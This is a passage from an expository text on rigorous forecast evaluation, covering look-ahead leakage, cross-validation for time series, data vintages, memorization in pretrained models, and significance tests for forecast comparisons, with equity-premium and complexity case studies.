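Suppose a forecaster at the end of December 2019 wants to predict inflation over the next twelve months. Ignoring publication delays, the last row she can train on is December 2018, whose outcome is inflation over 2019. The row for November 2019 has a full set of predictors, but its outcome runs to November 2020 and shares eleven months with the one she is trying to forecast. A program that splits the table by predictor date would put all eleven rows from January to November 2019 in the training set, even though their outcomes include part of 2020. The model would then be trained on inflation during the pandemic, which she could not have observed when making the forecast.

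At date t, the training rows must therefore stop at t − h, which leaves out the latest year of data when h is twelve months. The forecaster could instead fit a model that forecasts one month ahead and apply it twelve times, feeding each forecast back in. This uses nearly all the rows, but it also requires forecasts of the predictors.

### Expanding and rolling windows

At step 7 she can use an expanding or a rolling window, and the better choice depends on whether the relationship has changed. For least squares with five predictors, under the same ideal conditions as before, the expected squared error is 1.09σ² with 60 quarters and 1.04σ² with 120. If the relationship never changes, a 60-quarter rolling window raises the expected squared error by about 5% compared with using all 120 quarters.

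Now suppose one coefficient changed 60 quarters ago. The rolling window contains only rows from after the change. Half of the rows in a 120-quarter expanding window are from before it, so that window's estimate misses the new coefficient by about half of the change. If the predictor has variance 1, the two windows forecast equally well when the coefficient changed by 0.44σ, and the rolling window forecasts better when it changed by more.

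Forecasters rarely know whether such a change has happened. In one application in *The Surprising Robustness of Partial Least Squares* (2024), windows that always began at the first observation did not give smaller errors than windows of fixed length. Window length is also a tuning parameter, so a forecaster who tries 40, 60 and 80 quarters and reports the best result has tuned her model on the test data.

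### What one leaked step can do

Selecting predictors on the full sample does far more damage. The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* gives an extreme example with 50 cases, split evenly between two classes, and 5,000 predictors made of random numbers, so the true error rate of any method is 50%. The analyst first picks the 100 predictors that correlate most strongly with the classes across all 50 cases. She then cross-validates, which means dividing the cases into groups called folds, holding out each fold in turn, and fitting the model on the rest. Her model gives each held-out case the class of the most similar training case. Over 50 simulations, the cross-validated error averaged 3%.

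With 50 cases, the correlation between a useless predictor and the classes has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Among 5,000 such predictors, the 100 most strongly correlated with the classes therefore all have correlations of about 0.33 or more, ignoring sign. These 100 were selected using all 50 cases, including the ones later held out, so their correlations still averaged about 0.28 in a random ten of the cases. In new cases they would average zero.

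The remedy is to choose the 100 predictors again for each fold, without using the held-out cases. *K-fold cross-validation*, a page of Stanford course notes that includes a version of this example, applies the same rule to every step that uses the data. When cases are independent, steps that ignore the outcome are an exception, such as dropping the predictors that vary least. In forecasting, even those steps should use only data from the training window, because components extracted from the whole sample depend on future values of the predictors.

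The same mistake is easy to make with 60 quarters and 120 noise series. Suppose the forecaster picks the five series that correlate best with the target over all 60 quarters, fits a regression on the first 40 and tests it on the last 20. By a rough calculation, her squared error in the test will be about a fifth below that of a constant forecast. If she had picked the five series using only the first 40 quarters, the error would have been about 30% above it, correctly showing that the regression forecasts worse than a constant.

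Standardizing on the full sample usually does less harm, but it isn't harmless. New claims for unemployment benefits rose so much in 2020 that including that year in the standard deviation makes every earlier recession look small.

### Tuning with 60 quarters

Step 4 needs a second test inside the first, because the forecaster cannot use the test quarters to choose λ. With a training window of 60 quarters and a one-quarter horizon, her options include:

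| Method | Quarters used to fit | Quarters scored |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out the last 12 quarters | 48 | 12 |
| Time-ordered validation, starting after 40 quarters | 40 to 59 | 20 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, random quarters | 48 | 60 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, blocks of 12 quarters with four-quarter gaps around them | 40 to 44 | 60 |

Time-ordered validation repeats the main procedure on a smaller scale. In *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, Christoph Bergmeir describes it as extending the usual single split by moving quarters one after another from the test set to the training set. It never trains on the future, but here it scores only a third of the quarters, all recent. K-fold cross-validation scores every quarter, but it trains on quarters after the held-out ones, and usually on their immediate neighbours.

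If the noise in neighbouring quarters is correlated, a flexible model can fit the neighbours' noise and so appear to forecast the held-out quarter. *A note on the validity of cross-validation* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that K-fold works for purely autoregressive models as long as the models' errors are uncorrelated. This holds when a model includes at least as many lags as it needs, which is common in machine learning. In the paper's experiments, K-fold compared favourably with testing on the end of the sample.

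A forecaster can check the condition by testing the model's residuals for correlation over time. Caceres and Hyndman use the Ljung-Box test for this in *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, the documentation of a function. If the test finds correlation, the model has missed some of the target's dynamics. The cross-validated error may then be too low, and they advise against using it.

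Wide forecasting models often fall outside this result because they use other series besides the target's own past. When the forecast horizon h is longer than one period, neighbouring outcomes also overlap, so the errors are correlated no matter how many lags the model has. In these cases, it is safer to hold out blocks of observations with a gap of at least h periods on either side.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, disputes even the narrower result. Cross-validation ranks models correctly, on average, if the forecast for a held-out row is uncorrelated with the noise in that row, which is always true when rows are independent. In an AR(1), though, the noise in one quarter changes that quarter's value, which affects every later value. Those later values are in the training set, so the estimated coefficient depends on the held-out noise.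 This happens even when the noise is unpredictable, and the resulting bias can differ between models and so change which one ranks first.

Lusompa's objection is right in principle, but he does not measure the bias, and he notes that it disappears as T grows. Whether K-fold cross-validation chooses worse settings is an empirical question, and *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2019) found it among the best ways to choose them.

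In short samples, cross-validation also biases the choice towards models that are too simple, because each fold trains on fewer rows than the final model will. Under the ideal conditions of the earlier table, least squares with 30 predictors has an error of 2.03σ² when trained on 60 quarters, but 2.76σ² when trained on the 48 that five-fold cross-validation uses. With five predictors, the figures are 1.09σ² and 1.12σ². Cross-validation thus overstates the error of the large model by 36% and that of the small one by 2%.

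The chosen settings are also unstable. A different random division into folds or one more quarter of data can change λ substantially, though the effect on forecast error is often small. In the earlier example, where 50 uncorrelated predictors explain half of the variance, the best ridge penalty is 50 and gives a total error of 1.45σ². Halving or doubling the penalty raises that error by only 3% or 4%. All-or-nothing choices, such as whether to include a second component, are riskier, as Stock and Watson's large gain from adding one shows.

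One way to make the choice of settings more stable is to take the simplest model whose validation error is within one standard error of the lowest, a rule also found in the Stanford notes. Another is to average the forecasts from several settings instead of picking one.

### Data as they stood at the time

Step 2 rules out using the file a forecaster would download today, because agencies publish their figures late and then revise them. In early April, she normally has the unemployment rate for March but consumer prices only through February. A later file has both for March, so a test that uses its March row gives the model information published after the forecast date. She can avoid this by using the latest value of each series available on the forecast date, which would pair February prices with March unemployment.

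Revisions are harder to deal with. Statisticians publish a first estimate of GDP growth within weeks of the end of a quarter and revise it as better source data arrive. *MACROCAST* cites research that puts the average size of these revisions at more than one percentage point, at an annual rate. If growth was first reported as 1% and later revised to 2%, a test on today's data uses the 2% figure, which forecasters didn't have at the time. *MACROCAST* also cites a 2018 study by Eric Ghysels and colleagues, which found that macroeconomic variables predicted bond returns much less well when the researchers used the figures available at the time.

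ALFRED, an archive kept by the St. Louis Fed, stores earlier vintages of its data series. To use them, the forecaster repeats steps 3 to 6 on a different file for each forecast date. She must also decide in advance whether to score her forecasts against the first published outcome or a later revision, since this choice may change how the methods rank.

Even in a correct vintage, the old rows have been revised for years while the latest row contains first estimates, so a model is trained on better data than it forecasts from. This hardly matters for interest rates and stock prices, which are not revised.

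### Look-ahead in pretrained models

The seven steps control only the data the forecaster gives the model. A language model trained on text up to 2025 has processed thousands of reports about inflation in 2021. If she asks it to forecast 2021 inflation as though the current year were 2020, she may be testing its memory.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, show that language models can reproduce exact economic and financial figures from before their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data end. Telling the models to ignore anything after a historical date did not prevent this. Masking names and dates also failed, because the models could reconstruct them from the rest of the text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that the problem has no statistical solution within the training period, because once a model has processed the outcome, an accurate forecast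 could come from either skill or memory.

Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, report in *Total Recall?* that language models recalling data also mix first releases with later revisions, and figures for one period with those for earlier and later ones. For any given day in the past, a model is likely to treat some figure that was not yet released as already published, so it is a poor substitute for a forecaster of that time.

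*Fake Date Tests* (2026) introduces a way to catch models that use data from after their cutoff date. The researchers give a model a description of the economy and ask for a macroeconomic forecast, but they move the cutoff date further into the past. A model that obeyed the cutoff would rely on the description and general economic principles, so the calendar date it was forecasting would not matter. None of the models passed.

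Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, compared ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation for past periods with forecasts collected in real time, before the outcomes existed. The forecasts for past periods were about as accurate as existing benchmarks, while the real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale. Memory of the outcomes is the obvious explanation for the gap, but part of the gap may arise because a model forecasting in real time may also lack the latest data.

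Look-ahead bias can be smaller in other applications. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained language models only on text available at each date and used them to predict next-day stock returns from financial news. One of these models, ChronoBERT, earned a Sharpe ratio comparable to that of state-of-the-art models, so the researchers judged the bias in this application to be modest, but they stressed that it depends on the model and the task. One plausible reason for the difference is that an inflation figure appears in many articles, while a company's return on the day after a particular headline rarely appears in any.

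Researchers can also look for the change that should occur at a model's training cutoff. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) develops a measure of a model's exposure to the forecast material during training. For Llama-3.3-70B, the measure was clearly positive throughout the training period and fell to about zero in the year after its cutoff of December 2023. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares two models with different cutoffs, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In the months between the two cutoffs, only the newer model can have been trained on the outcomes, so a gap in accuracy that opens up in those months suggests memory. The newer model is also more capable, so only a change in the gap is informative.

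### Forecasting models trained on other people's series

Time series foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on large collections of series to forecast new ones without further training, raise the same issue with numbers instead of text. The leakage is direct if the collection included the test series and indirect if it included only related series. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on global stock indices through 2020. That model could use what it had learned about the COVID-19 crash to forecast any correlated series from the same months, even one outside its training data.

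The size of the effect is hard to measure because only data recorded after a model's release are certain to be new to it, and those data also differ from older data in other ways. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) avoids this problem with two experiments. One compares gauges that were in the training data of Chronos, a widely used model, with neighbouring gauges from the same network that were not. The other counts how many copies of a series must be added to a model's training data before its forecasts of that series noticeably improve. The effect was small in this setting but may not be small elsewhere, because researchers working with language models have found that even one copy of the test data improves the score.

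*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that most developers do not publish exact training cutoffs, so for most published models outsiders cannot check whether the training data included the test period. Finance and economics make up at most 0.09% of the training observations in the models where a count is possible, except for one model with about 1%. The study also argues that widespread leakage would have inflated the results of many models at once, yet most of those it tested did no better than the econometric benchmark. That is reasonable evidence against heavy leakage in this study, but the same argument would not apply to a test in which the pretrained models won.

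### Three defences and their costs

The cleanest defence is to train models only on data from before the test period. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents a family of language models with one cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) includes a model trained only on text up to 1999, which leaves more than two decades for testing. Both use small models (1.3 billion parameters in the case of DatedGPT), and the early cutoffs leave less text to learn from. If such a model forecasts badly, a larger one might still do well. The approach takes less computing for numerical series. In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) retrained their models from scratch for every test year, using only financial data up to the cutoff.

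Simulated training data avoid the problem in another way. *MACROCAST* is first trained on about ten million artificial series, which takes roughly a day on one graphics processor. It is then adapted using further series simulated from standard econometric models, which are estimated on the vintage of each forecast date. This adaptation takes nine minutes per vintage, so it can be repeated over four decades of data, and it prevents leakage from data revisions as well as from the model's memory. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) includes TabPFN, a model trained only on synthetic data, for the same reason. Some hindsight remains, because the people who choose the simulators know how economic series have behaved.

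The third defence is to test only on outcomes from after the cutoff. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this by collecting language models' estimates before each official release. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) points out that a model may still have trained on earlier data from the same series, since most public datasets have been in some model's training data. This weakens any claim that a model can forecast unfamiliar series, but it isn't a problem for forecasting US inflation, where past inflation is legitimate information.

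The greater drawback is the short test period. By the end of 2026, a model with a cutoff of December 2023 could be tested on less than three years of new data, which means fewer than three separate outcomes for twelve-month inflation. More recent models have even shorter test periods.

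## When is a measured gain more than chance?

A worthless model can beat the benchmark by luck, even in a test that follows all seven steps. If 40 quarterly forecasts give an MSFE ratio of 0.95, the forecaster needs to know how often a model no better than the benchmark would do as well. In 1995, Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the usual way to estimate this.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

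The test starts from the difference between two squared errors at each forecast date:

d(t) = (benchmark's error)² − (model's error)²

A positive d means that the model came closer. The average of d over the P forecasts is the reduction in MSFE, and the test divides it by its standard error:

DM = (average of d) / √(V/P)

For forecasts one period ahead, V is the variance of d. Forecasts h periods ahead have overlapping errors, so V also includes twice the covariances between values of d up to h − 1 periods apart. If the two forecasts are truly equally accurate, DM is approximately standard normal over a long test period, so a value above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

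The test doesn't require knowing how the forecasts were made, but it assumes that the mean and variance of d are stable over time and that values of d far apart in time are nearly unrelated. Goulet Coulombe points out that DM is related to the Sharpe ratio. If d is uncorrelated over time, DM equals the average gain divided by the volatility of the gains, times √P. A model with small, steady gains can therefore score higher than one with the same average gain concentrated in a single recession.

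In short tests, DM exceeds 1.645 too often. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction in 1997, which multiplies DM by

√((P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P) / P)

and compares the result with a t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom. With 40 forecasts one quarter ahead, the factor is 0.99 and hardly matters. For forecasts eight quarters ahead it is 0.81, so a DM of 2.0 shrinks to 1.6 and is no longer significant. At long horizons V can even come out negative, which makes the test impossible to compute. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that this happens frequently in samples of realistic size. Forty quarters contain only five separate two-year periods, which is very little from which to estimate seven covariances. Other estimators, which give distant covariances less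 weight, guarantee a positive V.

### What 40 quarters can show

Suppose two forecasts have Gaussian errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ = 0.9. Such a high correlation is plausible because the same surprises hit both. The square of each error has a variance of 2, and the two squares have a covariance of 2ρ², so the variance of d is

4 × (1 − ρ²) = 0.76

The quarterly difference in squared forecast errors has a standard deviation of 0.87, so over 40 quarters the standard error of the MSFE difference is 0.87/√40, or about 0.14. A true gain of 5% is about a third of that standard error. With a gain that small, the one-sided test would be significant about 10% of the time, compared with 5% for a model with no advantage.

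The test would need about 820 quarters, or 205 years, for a 5% gain to equal 1.645 standard errors. Even then, the measured gain would fall below that threshold half the time. Detecting the gain 80% of the time would take about 1,880 quarters.

The answer depends heavily on how closely the two forecasts' errors move together:

| Correlation between errors | Standard error over 40 quarters | Quarters for a 5% gain to reach 1.645 standard errors |
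|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 3,250 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 820 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 420 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 86 |

Shared errors cancel in d, so a forecaster can compare two variants of one model far more precisely than two unrelated models. This helps explain how Carriero and colleagues could find significant gains of only a few percent, since both of their methods used the same factors and the test covered more than 50 years. Real forecast errors are more often extreme than Gaussian ones, and a single quarter like the second of 2020 can contribute more to V than all the others combined.

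### When the benchmark is a special case of the model

Many comparisons are between a large model and a smaller one nested inside it, meaning that the large model becomes the small one if some of its coefficients are zero. For example, a constant forecast is nested inside a regression on five predictors. If the five predictors are useless, the two models are equivalent, but the larger model still requires estimating five coefficients. With 60 quarters of training data, under the earlier ideal conditions, its expected error is 1.09σ², compared with 1.00σ² for a forecast fixed at the true mean.

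The DM test therefore rejects too rarely when the predictors are useless. Over 40 forecasts, the average of d centres on −0.09 with a standard error of about 0.10, so DM centres near −1 instead of 0. A one-sided test that should reject 10% of the time would reject only about 1% of the time. *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (Clark and West, 2006) reports similar simulation results, with a median rejection rate below 1% for the nominal 10% test across 48 designs.

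Their remedy follows from a little algebra. Let e be the benchmark's error, and let the gap be the larger model's forecast minus the benchmark's. Then

d = 2 × e × gap − gap²

If the extra predictors are useless, they can't predict the benchmark's error, so the first term averages about zero. The second term, which is never positive, measures the noise that the extra coefficients add to the forecast. Clark and West add gap² back to d at each date and test whether the average result is above zero, using the usual thresholds of 1.282 for a 10% test and 1.645 for a 5% test. In each of their 48 designs, the adjusted 10% test rejected between 5% and 10% of the time, with a median of about 8%.

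The adjusted statistic is not exactly normal. Clark and West rely on tables computed for up to 20 extra predictors, and they acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the normal thresholds are safe. Their theory also assumes least-squares estimation. A forecaster who adds 120 predictors or replaces the regression with a random forest is outside the cases they checked.

The adjustment also changes what is being tested, from whether the larger model forecasts better to whether its added coefficients are zero. Suppose the five predictors truly explain 5% of the outcome's variance. The earlier table shows that, with 60 quarters of data, they must explain 8% for least squares to beat a constant forecast, so the larger model forecasts about 4% worse than the mean. In a long enough test, Clark and West's statistic would still correctly reject, because the coefficients are not zero, but a forecaster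 who has to issue a number next quarter should use the mean. In 2006, Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White proposed a test of which method forecasts better given the data available for estimation. They keep the training window at a fixed length and treat estimation error as part of the method, which makes the unadjusted DM statistic valid even for nested models.

Two models can also overlap, sharing some predictors while each has others of its own. If none of the unshared predictors matter, the forecasts converge as the training sample grows, and both the numerator and the denominator of the DM ratio shrink to zero. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, avoid this by adding a random perturbation to both.

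### The best of 20 worthless methods

All of these tests assume that the forecaster chose one model in advance. Suppose she tries 20 methods, each as accurate as the benchmark, and their measured gains are independent. The largest of 20 independent normal draws averages 1.87 standard deviations above zero. With a standard error of 0.14, the best method would on average appear to gain about 26% over the 40 quarters. The chance that at least one method passes a 5% test is 64%.

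The gains cannot be independent, because they share a benchmark. But if the methods' errors are related only through their correlation of 0.9 with the benchmark's errors, the correlation between any two gains is about 0.1, and the best method still shows a gain of about 24%. The largest gain is smaller when the methods resemble one another.

Halbert White's Reality Check, published in 2000, corrects for the search:

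1. Compute the average gain of every method over the benchmark and note the largest.
2. Draw blocks of test dates at random, with replacement, using the same dates for all methods. Recompute each method's gain on the drawn dates and subtract its actual gain, so that every method is as good as the benchmark in the resampled data.
3. Note the largest of these gains and repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest resampled gain exceeds the largest actual one.

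In the example, the best of the 20 methods would need a gain of about 39% to pass at the 5% level. Step 2 uses the same dates for all methods, which preserves the correlation between them, so the best of 20 near-copies of one model would need only a slightly larger gain than a single model would.

The Reality Check assumes that loss differences are stable, that estimation error is negligible, and that gains are approximately normal in long tests. Because of the normality assumption, White's theory does not cover nested models, as Inoue and Kilian (2002) point out in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*. The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the set of methods compared includes every method anyone tried. Inoue and Kilian note that if several researchers each try a different predictor and only the significant results are published, the effect is the same as if one researcher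 had searched through all the predictors.

Adding poor methods to the set can also weaken the Reality Check. With 80 added to the original 20, the required gain rises from 39% to about 45%, because step 2 treats even the worst methods as equal to the benchmark. Peter Reinhard Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability largely removes this problem. It divides each gain by its standard error, so that one erratic method cannot dominate the maximum. If a method trails the benchmark by more than √(2 ln ln P) standard errors (1.6 for P = 40 forecasts), the test keeps that method's poor average in the resampled data, where it then rarely produces the largest gain. The test still requires the full list of methods and stable loss differences.

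When there is no natural benchmark, a forecaster can use the model confidence set, which Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason introduced in 2011. She starts with all the methods and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, she drops the worst method and repeats the test on the rest. In long samples, the final set contains the best method with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The procedure again requires stable loss differences, and "best" means best among the methods she included. With 40 quarters, the final set would usually include all 20 methods above, because the data can do little to distinguish them.

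David Bailey and colleagues developed the probability of backtest overfitting for trading strategies, where a researcher may try thousands of settings on the same price history. To calculate it, a forecaster divides the test period into an even number of blocks, such as eight blocks of five quarters. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight. For each choice, she finds the method that did best on those four blocks and checks its rank on the other four. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of the 70 choices in which that method ranks in the bottom half on the other four blocks. For 20 equally good methods, it averages 50%.

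This procedure needs no formula for the distribution of the gains, but it treats the blocks as interchangeable. In 69 of the 70 splits, some of the quarters used to judge a method came before some of those used to select it, which is unrealistic if relationships drift. The measure also only compares the methods with one another. If one of 20 methods is consistently the best, the probability of overfitting will be close to zero even if all 20 forecast worse than the historical average.

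### Where the test starts and what it has to beat

A forecaster who tries only one model still chooses the date of the first forecast. Suppose she tests a worthless model on the last 40, the last 80 and all 120 quarters of the available test data. The three periods overlap heavily, but the chance that at least one result passes a 5% test is still about 10%. In 2012, Hansen and Allan Timmermann found that choosing this date after seeing the results can cause very large distortions in the test's false positive rate, and that false positives are most likely when the test period is short.

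Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, show how much the start can matter. They forecast the annual US equity premium with one predictor at a time and compare the result with the historical average. The figures are out-of-sample R² values, which they adjust for the number of coefficients:

| Predictor | First forecast 20 years into the data | First forecast in 1965 |
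|---|---|---|
| Stock market volatility | −27.1% | −2.4% |
| Dividend yield | −1.9% | −6.7% |
| Equity's share of new corporate issues | 2.0% | −1.0% |

Volatility looks very poor from the earlier start because its forecasts failed badly from 1930 to 1933. Welch and Goyal also plot the running total of d over time for every predictor. The line rises when the model forecasts better than the historical average and falls when it forecasts worse, so readers can judge the model from any starting date.

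Researchers have the same freedom in choosing the length of the training window. Testing only one length may also miss real predictive ability, so Inoue and Rossi's *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* proposes tests that evaluate a wide range of lengths together.

A forecast with no skill can show a gain if the benchmark is weak. Over 1872 to 2005, the equity premium averaged 4.85% a year with a standard deviation of 17.79%. A forecaster who always predicted the average would have an out-of-sample R² of about 7% against a benchmark of zero, since (4.85/17.79)² is 0.074, but no gain against the historical average. Guo and colleagues prove that if the predictors have no effect, the best ridge penalty is infinite and the model reduces to the historical average, which makes it the right benchmark for penalized models of returns. For macroeconomic targets, the benchmark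 should be the best simple forecast available. Stock and Watson's three components cut the squared error for industrial production by 45% relative to an autoregression, but by only 36% relative to a model with eleven established leading indicators.

### Do out-of-sample tests waste data?

Inoue and Kilian argue that an in-sample test produces no more false positives than an out-of-sample test if the researcher specified the model in advance. Adding useless predictors improves the in-sample fit, but an ordinary t-test or F-test accounts for this by raising the threshold for significance. They therefore question the high standing of out-of-sample tests. *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* quotes a textbook by Stock and Watson that calls such a test the "ultimate test of a forecasting model".

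A full-sample test also uses the data better than an out-of-sample test. Suppose there are 100 quarters of data and one predictor that explains 5% of the outcome's variance. By a rough calculation, a one-sided t-test on all 100 quarters would detect the predictor about 75% of the time, while a Clark–West test on forecasts for the last 40 quarters would detect it less than 40% of the time. The equivalence result explains part of this loss of power. For nested linear models with an expanding window, the usual out-of-sample statistic is approximately the in-sample statistic for the full sample minus the one for the first training window, so the evidence in that window, which may be most of the data, is not counted.

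Inoue and Kilian argue that out-of-sample tests offer no special protection when a researcher has searched over predictors, because she can see how each model's recursive forecasts did and then try another predictor. They propose adjusting the thresholds of both in-sample and out-of-sample tests for the search. In the published version, Inoue and Kilian (2005) also argue that data mining is not a plausible explanation for the common pattern of in-sample success and out-of-sample failure. They think a better explanation is that out-of-sample tests have less power.

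Diebold made a related complaint in 2015 about how his own test was being used. He and Mariano had designed it 20 years earlier to compare forecasts, such as those from two surveys, but researchers were using it to compare models, for which he recommended full-sample methods. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) replied that the test would have had little success if it had been confined to judgmental forecasts, because data on them are scarce.

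Welch and Goyal accept that in-sample tests have more power when the model is correct and stable, but they question whether it is stable. They use out-of-sample tests to check models that have already passed in-sample, so they measure the power of these tests only in simulations where the in-sample result was significant. For four predictors, the out-of-sample test detected a real, stable relationship in 67% to 85% of those simulations. They also note that if low power explained the poor out-of-sample results, forecasts should be poor in the early years, when there is little training data, and improve later, but their forecasts got worse over time.

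Inoue and Kilian's case is strong for the small, pre-specified linear regressions they analyse, but much weaker for wide data. No ordinary F-test exists for a random forest or for a regression with more predictors than observations. In-sample fit also reveals little about these models, since the forest fitted to pure noise had an in-sample R² of 0.86, so the forecaster has to hold data back in some form. Inoue and Kilian's warning about data mining still applies in full, because a test period stops being out of sample once the forecaster has used it to choose among models.

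### How many published predictors of stock returns survived?

Welch and Goyal's main aim was to recheck the predictors that finance journals had reported for the equity premium, using data to 2005. Their annual results cover 16 individual predictors and a regression on all of them together. Twelve of the 16 were not significant even in-sample. These are the other five models, with the first forecast 20 years into the data:

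| Model | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|
| Equity's share of new issues | 9.2% | 2.0% |
| Net new equity relative to market value | 8.2% | −5.1% |
| Investment relative to capital | 6.6% | −1.8% |
| Book-to-market ratio | 3.2% | −1.7% |
| All predictors together | 13.8% | −139% |

Only the first was significantly better than the historical average, and its success came from the oil shock of 1973–75. Over the last 30 years, its out-of-sample R² was −15%. The regression on all the predictors had the best fit of the five and by far the worst forecasts, with an error more than twice the benchmark's. A procedure that at each date chose the combination with the best past forecasts also failed, with an R² of −22.5%.

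Another predictor, which measures consumption relative to wealth and income, easily beat the historical average when it was built with coefficients its inventors had estimated on the whole sample. Its R² was 16.8%. When Welch and Goyal re-estimated the coefficients at each date using only earlier data, the R² fell to −4.3%.

*A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) updated an earlier study by adding 29 variables from 26 later papers and extending the data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant in sample. Of the rest, half forecast poorly out of sample. A small number of variables still performed reasonably well both in and out of sample.

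UCLA Anderson Review's *46 Possible Stock Market Strategies from Academics Get a Retest* describes an earlier draft, with data to 2020, in which only five of the 46 old and new variables predicted the premium at a statistically significant level. None of the five significantly outperformed holding the market in any of the simple trading strategies the researchers tried. If none of the 46 had predictive power and each had a 5% chance of passing the significance test, about two would be expected to pass. The retest also favoured the variables, because most of its period overlapped with the data used to discover them.

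The failures do not seem to come from careless original work. The researchers reproduced the published findings on the original data for all but two of the papers, both of which had data problems. A summary of the draft by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, shows how little a strong in-sample result guaranteed:

| Predictor | Frequency | In-sample t-statistic | Out-of-sample R² |
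|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate accruals (earnings that companies report before receiving the cash) | Annual | 2.98 | 16.7% |
| Investment relative to capital | Quarterly | −3.42 | 2.3% |
| Kelly and Pruitt's factor from many valuation ratios | Monthly | 3.44 | −2.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' index of investor sentiment | Monthly | 2.66 | −1.2% |
| Equity's share of new issues | Annual | −2.67 | −0.3% |

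The third and fourth predictors summarize many series with weights chosen to fit returns, much as partial least squares does, so a high in-sample t-statistic is weak evidence for them. The last predictor is the only variable that passed in the first study. Investment relative to capital failed in the first study's annual data but was among the five survivors in the draft. It forecast poorly from 1975 to 1998 and better afterwards.

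The reason so many predictors faded is unclear. The researchers who found them may have overfitted by running many backtests, market conditions have been more varied since 2000, and traders may have acted on the published findings until the effect disappeared. The five survivors in the draft were among the less cited variables, which fits the last explanation but could also be chance in so small a group.

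## Did a model with 12,000 parameters learn from 12 months of stock returns?

Most of the predictors that Welch and Goyal tested failed to beat the historical average. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) reported much better results from nearly the same predictors. They forecast the monthly US stock market return using models with up to 12,000 parameters, each fitted to only the previous 12 months. They concluded that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are. Several economists have since argued that the models learned almost nothing from those 12 months, and two of the three researchers have replied at length.

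### From 15 predictors to 12,000 features

The study started from 14 of Welch and Goyal's predictors and the previous month's market return, and turned them into random Fourier features:

1. Standardize the 15 predictors.
2. Draw 15 random weights from a standard normal distribution, add up the weighted predictors and double the sum.
3. Take the sine and the cosine of the result. These are two features.
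4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new weights, up to 6,000 times.
5. Each month, fit a ridge regression without an intercept to the last 12 returns, and forecast the next one.
6. Invest in the stock market in proportion to the forecast, and bet against it if the forecast is negative.

The features contain no information beyond the original 15 predictors, but a weighted sum of enough features can approximate almost any smooth function of those predictors. The researchers varied the number of features and the penalty, repeated the procedure with 1,000 sets of random weights, and averaged the results.

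They judged the strategy by its Sharpe ratio, calculated from monthly returns above a safe interest rate and multiplied by √12 to annualize it. According to Kelly's lecture slides, *The Virtue of Complexity*, the ratio kept rising with the number of features and reached about 0.4.

Holding the market earned about 0.5 over roughly the same period, so the strategy was not better on its own. Its appeal was that most of its return had little to do with the market's. The information ratio measures this by dividing the part of the average return that the market does not explain by the volatility of that part. It was about 0.30, which over 90 years gives a t-statistic of 2.8. An investor who combined the strategy with the market in the best proportions would have had a Sharpe ratio of about

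√(0.51² + 0.30²) = 0.59

### Why more features can help in theory

The paper also proves a theorem for the case where returns depend on the predictors through an unknown function, which a regression on P features approximates. The theorem assumes that P and T grow together with the ratio c = P/T held fixed. A higher c improves the approximation, so the strategy's expected return rises. Its volatility peaks near c = 1 and then falls, as in double descent. With enough shrinkage, the Sharpe ratio therefore rises with c throughout.

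This result holds only if the model is incomplete. 양 (2025), in *Virtue of Complexity*, lecture slides from Seoul National University, points out that if the regression already includes every relevant feature, the Sharpe ratio falls as c rises. Kelly considers the incomplete case the realistic one and advises forecasters to use the largest P they can compute. He adds that this does not justify adding arbitrary predictors.

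A strategy can have a good Sharpe ratio even if its forecasts have a poor MSFE. Doubling every forecast doubles both the average profit and its volatility, so the Sharpe ratio stays the same, but the squared errors can become much larger.

It is less clear how far the gains continue in practice. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) follows the same protocol but stops at 600 features, on the grounds that the empirical gains vanish beyond 50 features per month of data.

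### A weighted average of 12 returns

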